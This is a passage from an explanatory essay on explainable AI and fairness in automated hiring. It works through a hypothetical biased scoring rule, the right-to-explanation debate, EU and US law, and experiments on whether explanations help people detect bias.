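The explanation about experience made no significant difference to any of these ratings. The sexist explanation increased blame on the developer and, less strongly, on the company, but not on the AI. Participants who mentioned the people behind the system when justifying their ratings blamed the AI less than the others did.

The second study, with 406 people, was about a hospital system that classified a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. Participants read that, after waiting eight hours, she either received medication or died. A sexist explanation again increased blame on the developer, whereas blame on the hospital depended more on whether she died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may blame each party for what it can control, since developers decide what explanations the system gives and hospitals decide whether to use the system.

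Lima and colleagues see these results as a challenge to the idea that explanations help identify the person responsible. The challenge seems weaker than they suggest. An explanation that cites a lack of experience gives readers no sign that anyone did wrong, so they have little reason to blame anyone more. The sexist explanation did reveal a wrong, and people then blamed the humans involved. The first study also had too few participants to detect small effects reliably, so it could have missed one.

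A company whose system discriminates can expect more blame if the explanation reveals this. That gives it another motive to choose a flattering explanation, as Bordt and colleagues fear. But the studies do not show how explanations affect the blame placed on someone like Herbert, because in both stories the AI made the decisions and the "user" was an organisation. To test this, researchers would have to describe a manager who received an explanation before he decided, and vary what it contained and how long he had to read it.

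*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions.

### The case for a right to an explanation

April may expect the company to justify its decision even without a right to a justification. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used the results to decide which teachers to dismiss, and those who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

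Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. A right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden. For her, this interest is informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution.

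Part of this is planning one's own future. If April knew how the company scores experience, she could decide whether to wait two years and apply again. Another part is holding decision-makers to account, which requires her to be able to recognise and contest a mistake or an unfair rule. Vredenburgh also includes having a say in the rules, as citizens do when a government agency asks for comments on a draft regulation.

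These abilities require different kinds of explanation. To plan ahead, April needs a causal explanation, which gives the rules and what people generally have to do to satisfy them. To contest a decision or comment on a rule, she needs a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for having it. Suppose the company told her that it deducts points for area P because people who live far away tend to leave sooner. She could object that P is ten minutes from the office, which she could not have done if she had known only about the deduction.

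Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for a number of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants do not have a parent with legal training, and would not know what a red score was supposed to indicate or whether the test measured it well.

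The right applies to institutions that have power over people who cannot reasonably avoid them, such as those that hand out welfare benefits or credit. It also has to be affordable. A short explanation may be too vague to use, while a detailed one for each person may cost too much and be too hard to follow. Vredenburgh therefore proposes that institutions explain their rules in outline and that people have access to free help from experts, such as caseworkers for welfare claimants.

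A general description of how an algorithm works can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm that looked for welfare debts by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits in the other six, when she earned nothing. The algorithm would assign her $1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have claimed benefits while she was earning. Once campaigns had made the general method public, people could contest their debt notices without knowing the details of their own case.

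An outline would help April less if it left out the address, as a simplified version of the toy rule might. Vredenburgh also leaves open how far the right extends to hiring. She considers a single employer's decision less serious than a refusal of credit, and notes that US discrimination law requires employers to justify a hiring practice once there is a suspicious statistical pattern. April cannot see such a pattern from her own rejection, but an expert who collected complaints from many applicants might, which is one reason Vredenburgh wants free experts.

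### Objections to the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give people what they want from the right. On her view, a useful explanation identifies what made a difference to the decision, in a form that suits the recipient's purpose. But many of those purposes require the reasons behind a decision, which may be impossible to extract from an opaque system. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead.

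An audit of outcomes is a good way to hold a company to account, but it does not help April plan her next application. A counterfactual explanation would be enough for that, so she does not need the system's reasons. Taylor herself gives the example of a mortgage applicant who wants to know what to change.

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases no such right exists, because explanations are unnecessary, impossible to get or not the best way to secure what people want from them. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because people who get no explanation may never learn that the decision was unjustified.

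Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, focus on decisions in which people have to discover the right criteria while deciding. Herbert might realise only while reading April's application that work abroad is valuable for this post. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring explanations that serve self-advocacy, which have to be true and open to independent checking, would make such decisions worse. For example, if the company could use only criteria it had fixed and published beforehand, Herbert might have to ignore April's work abroad.

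They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require one in particular cases. This is a strong objection to demanding a full account of every hiring decision. It is weaker in April's case, because her complaint is about fairness, and the company could tell her that it had used her address without listing all its criteria.

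### What affected people ask

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let people choose what they wanted to know. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered the Austrian algorithm for sorting job-seekers, and half considered a wristband that monitors older people's health and raises an alarm if they fall. The participants included job-seekers, retired people, employment counsellors and care workers. Each had half an hour to question a researcher and then voted on whether to adopt the system.

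Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions into 26 kinds and compared them with an earlier list compiled from AI practitioners. That list already included many of the questions about data and technical details, but none of the 13 kinds about the system's context and use. People asked why an organisation wanted the system, who was responsible for it, how somebody could misuse it, and how it would affect relations between people. Those who saw high risks were more interested in the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked.

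Eleven of the 12 participants voted for the wristband. Five voted for the employment algorithm and six against, with no vote recorded for one participant. Participants became more confident in their decisions after hearing the answers, but they had trouble judging how well they understood the system, and some tried to leave understanding it to others.

These people were deciding whether to adopt a system, the part of self-advocacy that Vredenburgh describes as having a say in the rules. Somebody who has just lost a job opportunity may care more about what to change or how to appeal. But the questions suggest that a feature attribution would answer only a small part of what affected people want to know. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, is similarly broad. Besides the reasons for a decision, it lists information about the data, fairness,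 safety and impact, and about who is responsible and who to contact for a human review.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based solely on automated processing. Under Article 22, organisations may make such decisions only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. People can generally contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 15 lets people request it.

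The company could reply that April's rejection was not solely automated, because Herbert made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Herbert's approval might not stop April's rejection from counting as automated if he nearly always follows the system. If he weighs each application himself, April probably cannot use Article 22, and her right to information about the system's logic is also doubtful.

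In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in 2025, the Court explained what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the assessor believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

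The words "actually applied" require the explanation April receives to be faithful. A letter that mentioned only her experience would leave out a principle that lowered her score by 20 points.

*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, from Tech Policy Press, treats the GDPR and the AI Act as complementary protections against faulty automated decisions. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for selecting job applicants. These duties apply even when a system only assists a human decision-maker.

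| AI Act | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of the system | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions |
| Article 14 | Provider of the system | Design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its abilities and limits, and override it |
| Article 26 | Deployer, such as Herbert's company | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell affected people that it uses the system |
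| Article 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision to a person whom it seriously affects |

April will have to wait for some of this. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to hiring systems, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three articles, but it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so applicants may find it hard to use before the classification rules apply.

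### Information or understanding

Under these rules, the company has to give April the right information in a form that people can understand, but it doesn't have to ensure that she understands it. If she misreads the explanation, the company may still have met its legal obligations. Legislators could require companies to test their explanations on applicants and check what conclusions they draw.

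The AI Act comes closer to requiring Herbert to understand the system. Providers must build systems that overseers can understand, and his company must choose an overseer with the competence and training to understand them. Neither duty guarantees that he will understand April's result before he rejects her. Much will depend on what regulators count as the "support" that Article 26 requires. If support includes enough time to read the explanations, a company that allows three minutes for each application would be breaking the law. If it doesn't, the company could meet its duty by appointing a trained overseer, and then blame him for missing information he had no time to read.

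## What an explanation can show about bias

April can contest a biased rejection only if somebody notices the bias. An explanation of her score might reveal it or might not help at all, depending on how the system is biased and what the reader already knows.

### Kinds of bias

The simplest kind of bias is direct use of a protected attribute. The toy rule would have this bias if it deducted 20 points from every Black applicant. A faithful explanation of one such applicant's score would show the deduction.

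A system can also use a proxy for race, as the toy rule does with April's address. Removing race from the inputs does not remove the information about race, because other inputs still contain it. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) call this redundant encoding in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. An explanation of one decision can reveal a proxy, but only to a reader who knows what the input stands for.

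A system has unequal error rates if its mistakes affect one group more than another, for instance if it rejects a larger share of qualified Black applicants than of qualified white ones. It has unequal selection rates if it invites a larger share of one group than of another, whatever their qualifications. Nobody can see either in April's score, because rates are calculated from many decisions. To calculate error rates, an auditor also has to know who was qualified, and companies seldom find that out about people they turned away.

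Equal error rates and equal selection rates can conflict. Suppose 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants are qualified, perhaps because Black applicants had less access to earlier jobs. A system that made no mistakes would invite 60 per cent of the white applicants and 40 per cent of the Black applicants. It could equalise the selection rates only by rejecting qualified white applicants or inviting unqualified Black ones. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because an explanation of the system cannot show this.

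According to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), disparate treatment in American employment law means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, while disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice affects a protected group more harshly. The deduction for area P is disparate treatment if a developer chose P to keep Black applicants out, but it looks more like disparate impact if a neural network learned the deduction from old hiring decisions. April would read the same explanation in both cases, because it lists what the system used but not why anyone let the system use it.

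### An audit of the toy rule

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 Black and 800 white. The two groups are equally well qualified, and so are the people inside and outside P. 160 of the Black applicants and 80 of the white applicants live in P. Applicants from P need a degree and ten years of experience to be invited, and 20 per cent of them have both. Applicants from elsewhere need a degree and five years of experience, and 50 per cent of them have both.

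| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Invited from P | 32 of 160 | 16 of 80 |
| Invited from elsewhere | 20 of 40 | 360 of 720 |
| Invited in total | 52 of 200 (26%) | 376 of 800 (47%) |

The selection rate for Black applicants is 0.55 times the rate for white applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The toy rule's ratio is well below that threshold. Without the deduction for P, the rule would invite half of each group, and the ratio would be 1.

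The error rates differ even more. If every graduate with at least five years of experience counts as qualified, which is the standard for people outside P, then 100 Black applicants and 400 white applicants are qualified. The rule wrongly rejects 48 of these Black applicants (48 per cent) and 24 of these white applicants (6 per cent). April is one of the 48. The 24 white applicants all live in P and lost their invitations because of the same deduction.

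A system can pass the four-fifths rule and still use a proxy. If the deduction were smaller and 40 per cent of the applicants from P got an invitation, the company would invite 84 Black applicants and 392 white ones. The rates would be 42 and 49 per cent, and the ratio of 0.86 would pass, although 16 qualified Black applicants would still lose their invitations because of where they live. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, warned employers about this in 2023. Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* reports that the agency called four-fifths a rule of thumb and said that meeting it might not be enough to show that a hiring algorithm is lawful.

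### What each person could learn

Suppose April receives a feature attribution measured from zero. She sees that her address lowered her score by 20 points, and because she lives in P, she probably knows who her neighbours are. She can therefore assess this one decision, but she can't tell from her own score how Black applicants fare in general.

She also cannot check whether the explanation is true. Deck and colleagues cite a formal proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that a person who gets a single explanation from a remote system cannot detect a lie in it. Two applicants who compare letters have a better chance. If a friend of April's had the same degree and eight years of experience but lived outside P, the friend would score 62 points and get an invitation. April would then have grounds to doubt a letter that gave her experience as the reason for her rejection.

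Herbert needs the same ability as April but may lack her knowledge. If he knows who lives in P, he can suspect a proxy for race. Otherwise he might assume the deduction reflects commuting distance and find it sensible. He sees many applications, so he could notice that the deduction repeatedly decides the outcome. But he can't tell whether the system invites Black applicants less often unless somebody has recorded the applicants' race.

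A graduate with four years of experience who lives outside P scores 46 points and gets no invitation. Her attribution shows +16 for experience and +30 for the degree, with nothing for her address. She can work out that she needs one more year of experience, so she can act to improve her own application, but she cannot assess a deduction she has never seen.

She would learn more from an attribution measured from the average applicant. It would show +4.8 for her address, because the average includes the deductions for people who live in P, and she might wonder why her neighbourhood counted in her favour. The company's choice of comparison therefore determines whether 76 per cent of its applicants can see that addresses count at all.

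An auditor with a list of decisions and every applicant's race can calculate the ratio of 0.55 without any explanation. That allows her to assess the system as a whole, which neither April nor Herbert can do. If she also has to vouch for next year's decisions, she must predict them, and last year's ratio may not hold. Suppose all 200 Black applicants came from P next year while the white applicants stayed the same. The selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 20 per cent and the ratio to 0.43, although nobody had changed the system. An auditor who knew the rule could calculate this in advance.

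### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Researchers have promised much more than this. Deck and colleagues collected 175 articles from 2016 onwards that make claims about explainable AI and fairness, and sorted the claims into seven types. They found the literature highly optimistic but often vague about which explanation method would produce which kind of fairness for whom. Most of the claims are still partly defensible after their objections, though they do not give a verdict on each one.

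| Claim about explanations | Main objection | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people can fully understand an unfair system | Nothing, until somebody names the kind of fairness |
| They let people report on formal fairness, such as equal selection rates | How much a system uses race does not determine how each group fares | A faithful explanation can show direct use of a protected attribute |
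| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The search depends on a prior definition of unfairness | They can suggest which inputs to test |
| They let people reduce unfairness | Removing an attribute can leave its proxies in place or do harm | They can show developers what to change, though not whether the change worked |
| They inform people's judgements of fairness | Companies can manipulate explanations or choose flattering ones | It holds if the explanation is faithful and the reader knows the subject |
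| They make people regard a system as fairer | People may come to regard an unfair system as fair | It may happen, but it is not a benefit in itself |
| They let people apply their own sense of fairness | A human in the loop may just approve what the system recommends | It is possible, but only experiments can show whether it happens |

Researchers often look for bias by measuring how much a system relies on race or sex, which is a test of formal fairness. The most consequential mistake, which some have made, is to treat a low figure as a guarantee of equal selection rates. In the toy rule, race contributes nothing to any score, yet the ratio of selection rates is still 0.55. Common methods such as LIME and SHAP do not help here, because they ignore correlations between inputs.

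The inference fails in the other direction too. Suppose the company kept the deduction for P but gave the 20 points back to Black applicants who live there. Race would now make a large contribution to many scores, yet half of the Black applicants would get invitations, compared with 47 per cent of the white ones. Selection rates would be almost equal. (White applicants from P could then complain of direct discrimination, because they would lose points that their Black neighbours kept.)

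Deck and colleagues also question the assumption that using a protected attribute is always wrong. Their example is a standardised test for college admission. Students whose families can pay for coaching and repeat attempts get better scores, so the same score may predict different results at college for different groups. A system that ignores group membership will apply the pattern that fits the majority to everyone. If a developer saw race in an attribution and deleted it without checking, she might make the predictions worse for the people she wanted to protect. This problem does not arise in the toy example, because the groups are equally qualified and experience means the same in both. But the developer could not tell from an attribution alone which situation she was in.

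The claim that explanations inform people's judgements is better supported, though it depends on who chooses the explanation. John-Mathews, whose work Deck and colleagues discuss, calls an explanation's capacity to reveal an unfair incident its "denunciatory power". His experiment showed that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation with the least denunciatory power, because it attracts the fewest complaints. This supports Bordt and colleagues' worry about companies that choose among several accurate explanations. In April's case, the counterfactual about two more years of experience is true but has almost no denunciatory power.

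Uncovering a bias does not remove it, and the system may have others that the explanation did not reveal. These are reasons to doubt the more sweeping claims even without Deck and colleagues' finer distinctions, but such claims are still made. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, lists fairness among the benefits of explanations on the grounds that they can uncover bias and thus ensure fair decisions.

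### When the explanations themselves are unfair

An explanation can also be less accurate for one group than for another. The simplified version of the toy rule that leaves out the address gives the right score for 76 per cent of all applicants. But it is right for 720 of the 800 white applicants (90 per cent) and only 40 of the 200 Black applicants (20 per cent).

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the fairness of explanations as a field of its own, because earlier surveys reduced it either to the fairness of outcomes or to the general quality of explanations. The simplified rule supports this argument, because making the decisions fair would not by itself fix the explanations. Even if the company had an excellent reason for the deduction, Black applicants would still get wrong explanations far more often than white applicants.

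The same paper counts the fairness of recourse as a special case. Recourse is what a rejected person can do to get a better result. A graduate with four years of experience needs one more year if she lives outside P and six more if she lives in it, so most Black applicants have a much longer wait. An audit of selection rates does not measure this difference, but anyone who could compare several counterfactual explanations would see it. The explanations seem less clearly at fault here, because each correctly describes what the applicant has to do and the unfairness lies in the rule.

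### Whether statistical tests can replace explanations

Some of the researchers Deck and colleagues cite think, much like Bordt and colleagues, that fairness audits do not need explanations. There are good reasons for this view. The audit above would work just as well for a neural network with a billion parameters, and an auditor who counts decisions can't be misled by a rationale that omits the biased factor. The auditor can also run the system on old applications before the company uses it, whereas April gets her explanation only after she is rejected.

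But the auditor has to know each applicant's race, and in the United States this information may become harder to get. Federal guidelines from 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, require employers to keep the data needed to analyse their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* reports that on 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission submitted for White House review a rule that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts, probably including those on how to identify adverse impact. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the duty to keep the data.

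The EEOC (2026) also proposed in July to abolish the reports larger employers file on the race and sex of their workforce. According to *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, a final version went to the White House on 9 November, and employers must treat the reporting duty as still in force until that version takes effect. Losing the applicant records matters more for an audit like this one, because the reports cover people who already have jobs and nobody could have calculated the rates of 26 and 47 per cent from them. Companies could keep collecting such data voluntarily, but Duane Morris warns that this carries a legal risk because the agency now believes the practice may facilitate discrimination.

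None of this makes the deduction for P lawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act imposes liability for disparate impact, an agency cannot repeal it, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Some states are moving the other way. Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and New Jersey's rules on disparate impact cover automated hiring tools. Still, a plaintiff who has no figures on applicants will find it hard to prove a disparity, and the best evidence available may be an explanation that lists the address, together with public information about who lives in P.

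Auditors can work without applicants' data by inventing applications and changing only the names, as in the hiring experiments described earlier. They would find nothing wrong with the toy rule this way, because April's application would score 42 points under any name if her address stayed the same. Deck and colleagues make a similar objection to explanations that change a person's race and hold everything else fixed, since these ignore how race is connected with the other inputs. A tester could change the address as well, but she would first have to suspect that it was a source of bias.

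Bias against small groups can also be difficult to detect. April is a Black woman, and a system may be biased against Black women without being biased against Black people or women in general. Suppose there are four groups of 100 applicants each, and the system invites 60 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 60 white women. It has invited 45 per cent of Black applicants and the same percentage of white applicants, men and women. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would find equal invitation rates, even though Black women were invited half as often as Black men.

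She could check each combination of race and sex instead, but real companies rarely have 100 applicants in each. If ten Black women apply and three get invitations, their 30 per cent rate is well below four-fifths of 47 per cent. Yet if each had a 47 per cent chance, three or fewer would get invitations more than one time in five by luck alone. An explanation of April's score is no less reliable when few applicants resemble her. It may still miss the problem, because an attribution that gives race and sex separate shares does not necessarily show that the system penalises the combination.

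A ratio of 0.55 also does not show what caused the disparity. An auditor who has the applicants' addresses can investigate this without examining the system itself. Within P, the company invites 20 per cent of both Black and white applicants, and outside P it invites 50 per cent of both. The gap disappears when she compares applicants from the same area, so address accounts for all of it. Statistics are enough to find the cause in a simple case like this, but a real system may use thousands of inputs, and an attribution could suggest which ones to group applicants by.

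The cause of a disparity may become more important in court. In June 2026, the US Justice Department issued an opinion that would require plaintiffs to show that a specific employment practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the opinion does not have the force of law, but predicts that employers will use its arguments. If judges accept those arguments, a low selection rate for Black applicants would not be enough, and April would need to identify the deduction.

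The company and April can agree that the address made the difference and still draw opposite conclusions. The company can say it treated Black and white applicants from the same area alike. April can answer that she objects to treating P differently at all. The figures are consistent with both positions. Under Title VII, an employer whose selection procedure has a disparate impact must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The explanation suggests an obvious one, the same rule without its last term.

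The company might defend the deduction by saying that people from P tend to leave sooner. Neither April's attribution nor the ratio of 0.55 is evidence for or against this. To check it, the company would have to look at how long its past employees stayed. But if it has used the rule for years, the only P graduates it hired will have had at least ten years of experience, so its records would include nobody from P with eight years, as April has.

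## Experiments on detecting bias with explanations

An explanation that lists April's address gives Herbert a chance to notice that the system is biased. To find out whether people notice such bias, researchers have had them work with deliberately biased systems and measured three outcomes. In Herbert's case, these would be whether he calls the system unfair, whether he spots which rejections the deduction for area P caused, and whether he makes fairer decisions by inviting qualified people whom the system turned down because of their address.

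None of these guarantees the others. If Herbert hears that the system is biased but not how, he can call it unfair without knowing which rejections to reverse. If he invites April because he likes her application and never looks at her score, he makes a fairer decision without noticing any bias.

### Early experiments

The first results concerned people's opinions. *Explaining Models* (Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared how different styles of explanation affected judgements of fairness. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), explanations showing the outcomes of similar cases helped people notice unequal treatment. Explanations of how each feature affected the decision made people more confident that they understood the system and more inclined to call it fair. A company could therefore improve people's opinion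 of a system by changing only the style of its explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to depend on an irrelevant signal. They tested whether explanations would reveal the signal to somebody who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also wrongly suggested that a model depended on a signal it did not use.

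*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) studied the diagnostic decisions of 457 clinicians. Their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. It fell by about 9 points when they also saw explanations, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

### Objecting more often and objecting better

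An explanation can make Herbert object to more of the system's rejections without making him better at finding the unfair ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) separate these effects using signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people tell a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes unfair outputs from fair ones, and response bias is how readily they object, given the same evidence.

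Measuring them takes two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of unfair outputs she objects to, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of fair outputs she objects to. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

> Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
>
> Criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. A person with a sensitivity of 0 cannot tell fair outputs from unfair ones. A person with a lower criterion needs less evidence before she objects.

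Suppose Herbert reviews 100 rejections, of which 20 are unfair.

| | Unfair rejections he objects to | Fair rejections he objects to | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| A general warning about bias | 16 of 20 | 26 of 80 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Information about who lives in P | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

After the warning, Herbert catches six more unfair rejections, but he also objects to 18 more fair ones. His sensitivity has not changed, and he now judges 70 of the 100 cases correctly instead of 82. The information about P lets him catch the same six without any extra false alarms. A study that counted only the unfair rejections he caught would rate the warning and the information as equally good. (The warning might still be worth giving if an objection only leads to a second look at the application.)

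An experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) shows how this can happen. An AI system predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and, as ScienceBlog reports, participants could override its predictions. According to Goyal and colleagues, explanations that highlighted protected features made the system seem less fair. The less fair participants thought the system was, the more often they overrode it, even where this made the outcome less fair. They did not get better at choosing when to override it.

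Researchers can count hits and false alarms only after they have decided which outputs are unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) imagines a provider that uses the four-fifths rule as its own standard for a hiring system. Drawing on Langer, Baum and Schlicker, the paper points out that an overseer may see the selection rates and still think the process fair. The provider's standard would count her response as a miss, but she may have understood the figures and rejected that standard.

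Recommendations can also change people's criterion, which is how much evidence they require before saying that something is present. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme was present among 16 words. Some had no help, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The recommendations made people readier to say that the theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people without help, and 0.34 lower when the recommendations came with explanations and signs of uncertainty. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about such tasks were more sensitive, but this knowledge made no difference to their criterion.

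Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". But people without help started from a very cautious criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations brought them closer to neutral. The word puzzles also had nothing to do with unfairness. The experiment shows that a recommendation can change how much evidence people want without changing how well they judge it, and that measuring only accuracy can miss this change.

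### Protected attributes and proxies

Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice bias that occurs through a proxy. They showed 350 people profiles of loan applicants, along with a model's predictions of whether they would repay on time. The profiles came mostly from a real lending website, but the researchers added either the applicant's gender or university, which could be a women's college. They trained the models on data in which women repaid less often than men.

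Each participant judged ten applicants and then said whether the model had been fair to both genders. Some participants saw a chart showing how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction. Before judging ten more applicants, everyone learned that the model had favoured men and failed the four-fifths test. Some of the participants who saw applicants' universities also learned which colleges were associated with women.

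| | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | More aware of unfairness; decisions less equal | No change in opinion; decisions less equal |
| Disclosure of the bias, without explanations | No significant change | More aware of unfairness if also told about the colleges; decisions unchanged |
| Disclosure of the bias, with explanations | No change in opinion; more women accepted, but no significant change in the ratio | More aware of unfairness; decisions more equal |
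| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | More aware of unfairness; decisions unchanged | More aware of unfairness; decisions unchanged |

The first row is the most troubling for anyone who hopes explanations will correct bias. People who saw that the model used gender were better at recognising that it was unfair, but they accepted fewer women than people who saw no explanation. When the model used universities instead, explanations made decisions less equal and did not make people more suspicious.

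A possible reason is that some participants took the chart as evidence about the colleges themselves. They commented that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Herbert could make the same mistake with the toy rule by seeing the 20-point deduction for P and concluding that something must be wrong with applicants who live there.

The last row shows a limit to the benefit of disclosure. Participants who saw explanations and universities made more equal decisions after the disclosure than before it, but their decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who had received neither explanations nor disclosure. The disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm that the explanations did. It is also unclear how much of the change came from what participants learned, because nobody judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure. Participants may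 instead have guessed what the researchers wanted after reading that lenders should follow the four-fifths rule.

"More equal" means that women's acceptance rate came closer to men's. Each set of ten applicants contained five women and five men. The model accepted two of the women and three of the men, so a participant could have equalised the rates by also accepting any one of the women it had rejected. The experiment therefore measured participants' opinions and decisions, but not whether they could identify the women whom the model had rejected because of their gender or college.

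The researchers made women in the data less likely to repay, to imitate a biased history. As a result, participants who went along with the model's bias became more accurate by the researchers' measure. Someone who cares most about equal error rates might judge these decisions differently.

### Screening applicants with a biased system

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to Herbert's. They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. In the first trial, participants received no recommendations (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). In later trials, the recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

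*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that participants showed little bias when they worked alone but followed a severely biased AI's choices about 90 per cent of the time. So a company cannot assume that a fair-minded manager with the final say will correct a biased system. The figure does not show whether participants failed to notice the bias or noticed it and followed the AI anyway. An explanation would be more likely to help if they had failed to notice it.

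Data from a real recruitment platform also suggest that people can be less biased than the system that assists them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters who searched a database of CVs by hand, an AI that matched candidates to jobs, and the two combined. The recruiters' lists were fairer with respect to gender than the AI's, and results were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. If the same is true of Herbert, he has another reason to choose his own candidates before he sees the system's list.

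### Group-level figures for people who are not auditors

An auditor can see unequal selection rates that no single explanation shows, so it might help to give those figures to Herbert and April too. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. The study used a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to candidates. The candidates were invented, and the researchers had built in biases by age, gender and language fluency. For each group of candidates, the dashboard showed an overall score and four measures of fairness, including the ratio used in the four-fifths rule.

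Participants chose an attribute and named the group that it disadvantaged most. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", so a more clearly worded question might have led to more correct answers. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Neither a test of understanding nor participants' own sense of understanding predicted who would answer correctly, but people who spent more time on the task were more likely to succeed.

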